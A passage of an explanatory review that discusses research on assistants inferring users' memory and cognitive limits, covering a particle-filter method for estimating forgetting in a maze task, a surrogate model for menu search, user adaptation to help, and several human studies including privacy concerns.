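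The same action is also evidence of what the user currently remembers. Even under θ = 0.2, it raises the probability that they have forgotten the object from 36% to 91%. An assistant can use this estimate of current memory immediately, because even someone with a good memory may need a reminder.

Exact inference is impractical because, according to Zhu and colleagues, it takes on the order of |S|ᵗ × t! operations, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. The filter takes on the order of Nθ × Nₕ × t × |S| operations, where Nθ is the number of outer particles and Nₕ the number of inner particles for each. With 50 states, 10 steps, 11 values of θ and 100 memories for each value, exact inference would take about 4 × 10²³ operations and the filter about 550,000. The filter still slows down as t grows, because it recomputes each belief from the whole history.

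The filter is fast partly because most of the computation happens beforehand, in training a policy for every candidate θ. The method therefore suits a single limit with a few possible values. A single policy that takes θ as an input, as in the mouse-pointing studies, would avoid the need to train a separate policy for each value.

### How far to trust a very small error

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated users, five times for each of the 11 values of θ. After 100 steps, the posterior mean differed from the true θ by 0.0087 on average, with a standard error of 0.0035. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78.

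For one user with θ = 0.4, even the first action shifted the posterior sharply. The posterior was then uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on the right value. Zhu and colleagues give this as an example of limited identifiability, since users with different rates of forgetting can act alike for a while.

An error of 0.0087 is less than a tenth of the gap between neighbouring values of θ. The error can be this small only because every simulated user had one of the 11 values the filter was choosing from. The average would be about the same if 50 of the 55 runs ended exactly right and the other five were one value off. A real person's θ could be any number between 0 and 1. If all are equally likely, even the closest of the 11 values will be off by 0.025 on average, almost three times the reported error.

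The filter confused θ = 0.4 with 0.6 rather than 0.5, although users with θ = 0.5 should behave more like those with θ = 0.4. Training each policy separately may explain this, since repeated training of the menu model showed that policies can differ for reasons unrelated to the constraint. The simulated users followed the same 11 policies that the filter used to interpret them. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising the quirks of a particular policy, which would not help with a real person. Training a second set of policies for the simulated users would show how much this matters.

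The filter also had the right model of the maze and of forgetting, and only θ was unknown. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. It makes forgetting equally likely at every step, whereas people's forgetting usually slows down over time, and someone who repeats "ball" under their breath may not forget at all. If such a person remembered the ball, the filter would infer a low θ and then predict that they would do equally well when too busy to rehearse.

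It is also unclear how noisy the simulated users were. Under the paper's formula, exp(τQ), a higher τ means fewer mistakes, but the appendix describes a higher τ as making actions more random and attributes the filter's poorer results at τ = 10 to this randomness. The main results used τ = 3. If one of two actions is worth 0.5 more than the other, a user with τ = 3 picks it 82% of the time under the formula, but only 54% of the time if the code divides Q by τ. The results at τ = 10 fit the appendix's description better, so anyone who reuses the model should check the code before choosing a value for τ.

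### Silence, reminders and advice

Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant on top of the filter. The assistant has access to the correct arm but not to the user's memory. At each step it can do nothing, remind the user of something they saw earlier, or tell them where to go next. It earns the same reward as the user, minus a small penalty for a reminder and a larger one for advice. It learned when to use each kind of help through reinforcement learning.

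The assistant rarely stepped in for users with θ up to 0.3. It gave far more help, both reminders and advice, to users with θ between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on advice from 0.9 upwards. It also learned to time its help, tending to remind moderately forgetful users near the end of a trip, just before the turn, when they had little time left to forget again. It gave a user with θ = 1 a single piece of advice at the last step.

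Zhu and colleagues explain the switch to advice by saying that very forgetful users would lose a reminder immediately. But in their model, a reminder takes effect after that step's forgetting, so it lasts for at least one action. A simulated user with θ = 1 has never remembered the object in training, so it may not have learned what to do with the memory, which could also explain the switch.

These results show that the assistant gives different help to different users. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much more often users reached the correct arm with its help. They also don't report whether an assistant that reminded everyone just before the turn, and so didn't need to estimate θ, would have done as well.

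### A menu assistant that responds in milliseconds

The maze is small enough for precomputed policies. But fitting the menu-search model just once had taken around 700 hours of processor time, far too long for an assistant that has to respond between two eye movements. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) replaced the model with a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate it.

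The surrogate has two parts. The first converts each observed action, and the situation in which the user took it, into a list of numbers, then combines these lists into a short summary of the user, called z, and a measure of how uncertain z is. The second takes z and a new situation and predicts the user's next action. Both parts are differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in the input would change the prediction. The original simulator isn't differentiable, so it is hard to combine with other machine-learning software.

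Hämäläinen and colleagues trained the surrogate on about 1,000 simulated users. It predicted 95.3% of a new user's actions after watching them complete one search, and 95.5% after nine. The original model, given the user's true constraints, predicted 97.0%. Predicting what the average user would do was right 92.1% of the time, because most simulated users had settled on a few similar strategies. After nine searches, the surrogate's improvement over this baseline was therefore about 70% of the original model's.

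They also tried training on a faulty model, in which about 35% of eye movements went to random places. The surrogate's accuracy after nine searches fell to 86.5%, but it was 92.6% when a quarter of the training data came from the faulty model and the rest from correct users. Adding data from the faulty model helped when fewer than about 200 correct users were available and hurt when there were more. A designer with little data may therefore be better off with an imperfect model than with none. But random errors are a mild fault, and Hämäläinen and colleagues say systematic errors still need study.

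The assistant worked with a menu of eight submenus, each containing eight items. If the user didn't find the target in the first submenu, the assistant used their eye movements to predict which submenu they would want next, and highlighted it. The table compares several versions of the assistant. MAML briefly retrains a network for each user, and a transformer is the type of network used in language models.

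| Assistant | Average search time | Time saved | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 s | | |
| MAML | 4.09 s | 14% | 1,175 ms |
| Transformer | 2.92 s | 39% | 1 ms |
| Surrogate | 2.59 s | 46% | 8 ms |
| Told the target in advance | 2.58 s | 46% | |

Users acted about every 300 milliseconds, so MAML was too slow to keep up. The surrogate saved almost as much time as an assistant given the target from the start.

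The surrogate is fast and can describe many kinds of user, but no number in its summary z stands for recall or fixation duration. Hämäläinen and colleagues note that the method can't directly infer parameters defined in advance. A designer could use an estimate of recall, but not z, to predict how a user would behave with a new layout. The nested filter is limited to a few values of θ, but each value has a meaning that carries over to other tasks, provided the memory model is right.

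### Users who come to rely on help

Both assistants depend on assumptions about how users react to them. In the menu, a highlighted item always draws the user's eyes and seems more relevant than it otherwise would. In the maze, the user always believes a reminder, but takes advice only when their uncertainty is above a fixed threshold, so a user who is confidently wrong would ignore it. Neither simulation accounts for users getting annoyed with the assistant.

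The assistant's help also affects what it can infer from the user's actions. Suppose users with a good memory turn the right way 90% of the time without help, and users with a poor memory 55% of the time. After one correct turn, the probability that a user has a good memory rises from 50% to 62%. But if the assistant gave a reminder just before the turn, both kinds of user might get it right 95% of the time, and a correct turn would then be no evidence of a good memory. An assistant that ignored the effect of its own reminders would be 92% sure of a good memory after five such turns, and would stop helping someone who may badly need it.

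Zhu and colleagues avoid this error by including the help in the probability of each action. This keeps the help from biasing the estimate, but it can't recover the missing information. An assistant that helps at every turn will learn little about whether the user still needs help, so it may occasionally have to withhold help to find out.

A harder problem is that people may change their strategy because they expect help. The simulated users in the maze follow policies they learned without an assistant. Suppose a real user with a perfect memory notices that the assistant always announces the correct arm. If the limit is 100 steps and visiting the room takes two of about eight steps, the user does better by skipping the room once they expect to be told the correct arm at least 96% of the time. They then head straight for the turn, just like a user with θ = 1. The filter will infer that they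 remember nothing, and the assistant will keep telling them where to go, which gives them more reason to skip the room.

*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for conventional assistants. These assistants treat the user as part of their environment and assume it always responds to the same action in the same way. If the user's policy changes, that assumption fails, and standard learning algorithms may never find the best way to help. The assistant may also get credit for poor suggestions that the user has learned to work around.

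They propose modelling the user and the assistant as two agents, each with its own observations, beliefs and policy. The best assistance is the policy π_A that maximises J(π_U, π_A), the user's expected total reward when the user follows π_U and the assistant follows π_A. If π_U is known and fixed, this is an ordinary POMDP like the one Zhu and colleagues solved. If both policies can change, the problem is usually intractable and the designer has to simplify it. The designer could train the simulated users with assistants of varying reliability, so that the filter can infer both how much help someone expects and how fast they forget. To tell these apart, the assistant could stay silent on a few trips. A user with a good memory should start visiting the room again, while a user with θ = 1 will keep guessing.

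### Assistants tested with people

The closest test with real users is *Balancing the Mental Load*, by van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, in which an assistant estimated how many items a person could hold in memory. In the study, 120 people played a bomb-defusing game with 12 rounds. In each round, the assistant chose how many wires to name for the player to remember. It started with equal probabilities for capacities from 3 to 10 wires and updated them after each answer, allowing for a 10% chance that an answer was misleading. If a player recalled six wires correctly in the first round, the probability that they could remember at least six would rise from 63% to 94%.

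Players made significantly fewer errors with this assistant than with a simple rule that added a wire after every correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row. The average number of wires did not differ significantly between the two. Van Sinttruije and colleagues' regression implies that accuracy fell from about 75% in the first round to 34% in the last under the simple rule, and rose from 41% to 83% with the assistant.

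The comparison favours the assistant, though. The rule it was compared with adds a wire after one success but removes one only after two failures, so it keeps raising the load until people fail more than 60% of the time. That is reasonable for finding someone's limit but not for avoiding errors. The assistant's model also had two drops in capacity built in, one in the middle of the game, when it became more stressful, and another towards the end, as players tired. Some of the late improvement may come from this schedule rather than from what the assistant inferred about each player. A second version, tuned on data from earlier players, did no better than the original. Nobody measured the players' memory separately, so the study is better evidence that adapting the load helps than that the estimates were right.

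An assistant can also use an estimate of what someone knows to decide how much to say. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch the readings of four drones and click on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene told participants about some of the problems to come. One assistant announced each problem in full, in the order they arose. The other left out whatever participants could infer from the briefing, for instance by saying "battery low" without naming the drone. It used the time saved to announce other problems.

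Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. When the assistant adapted to them, they detected more problems and did so sooner. The advantage was largest in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems, although the assistant's model had predicted the largest gain for people who already knew the most. Das and colleagues set people's knowledge through the briefing, so the assistant didn't have to infer it. If a filter like Zhu and colleagues' wrongly inferred that someone remembered which drone was failing, the alert "battery low" could leave that person searching all four drones.

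A correct estimate doesn't guarantee good timing either. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an assistant that used people's eye movements to infer where they were struggling with a text. In early pilots, it offered help during reading and often interrupted at a bad moment, even when it was right about the difficulty. The researchers moved the help to after the reading. In the maze, a reminder has the same penalty whenever it comes, so the penalty didn't teach the simulated assistant to wait for a convenient moment.

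People with memory loss may have a different objection, which is about privacy. *REMORA* (2026) presents a voice assistant that records conversations with consent and offers a cue only when it is likely to help. Its survey and a pilot with people who have memory problems indicated that privacy limits adoption more than accuracy does. An assistant that estimates θ would have to watch everything its user does. Many people would not want their employer or insurer to see its estimate of how quickly they forget.
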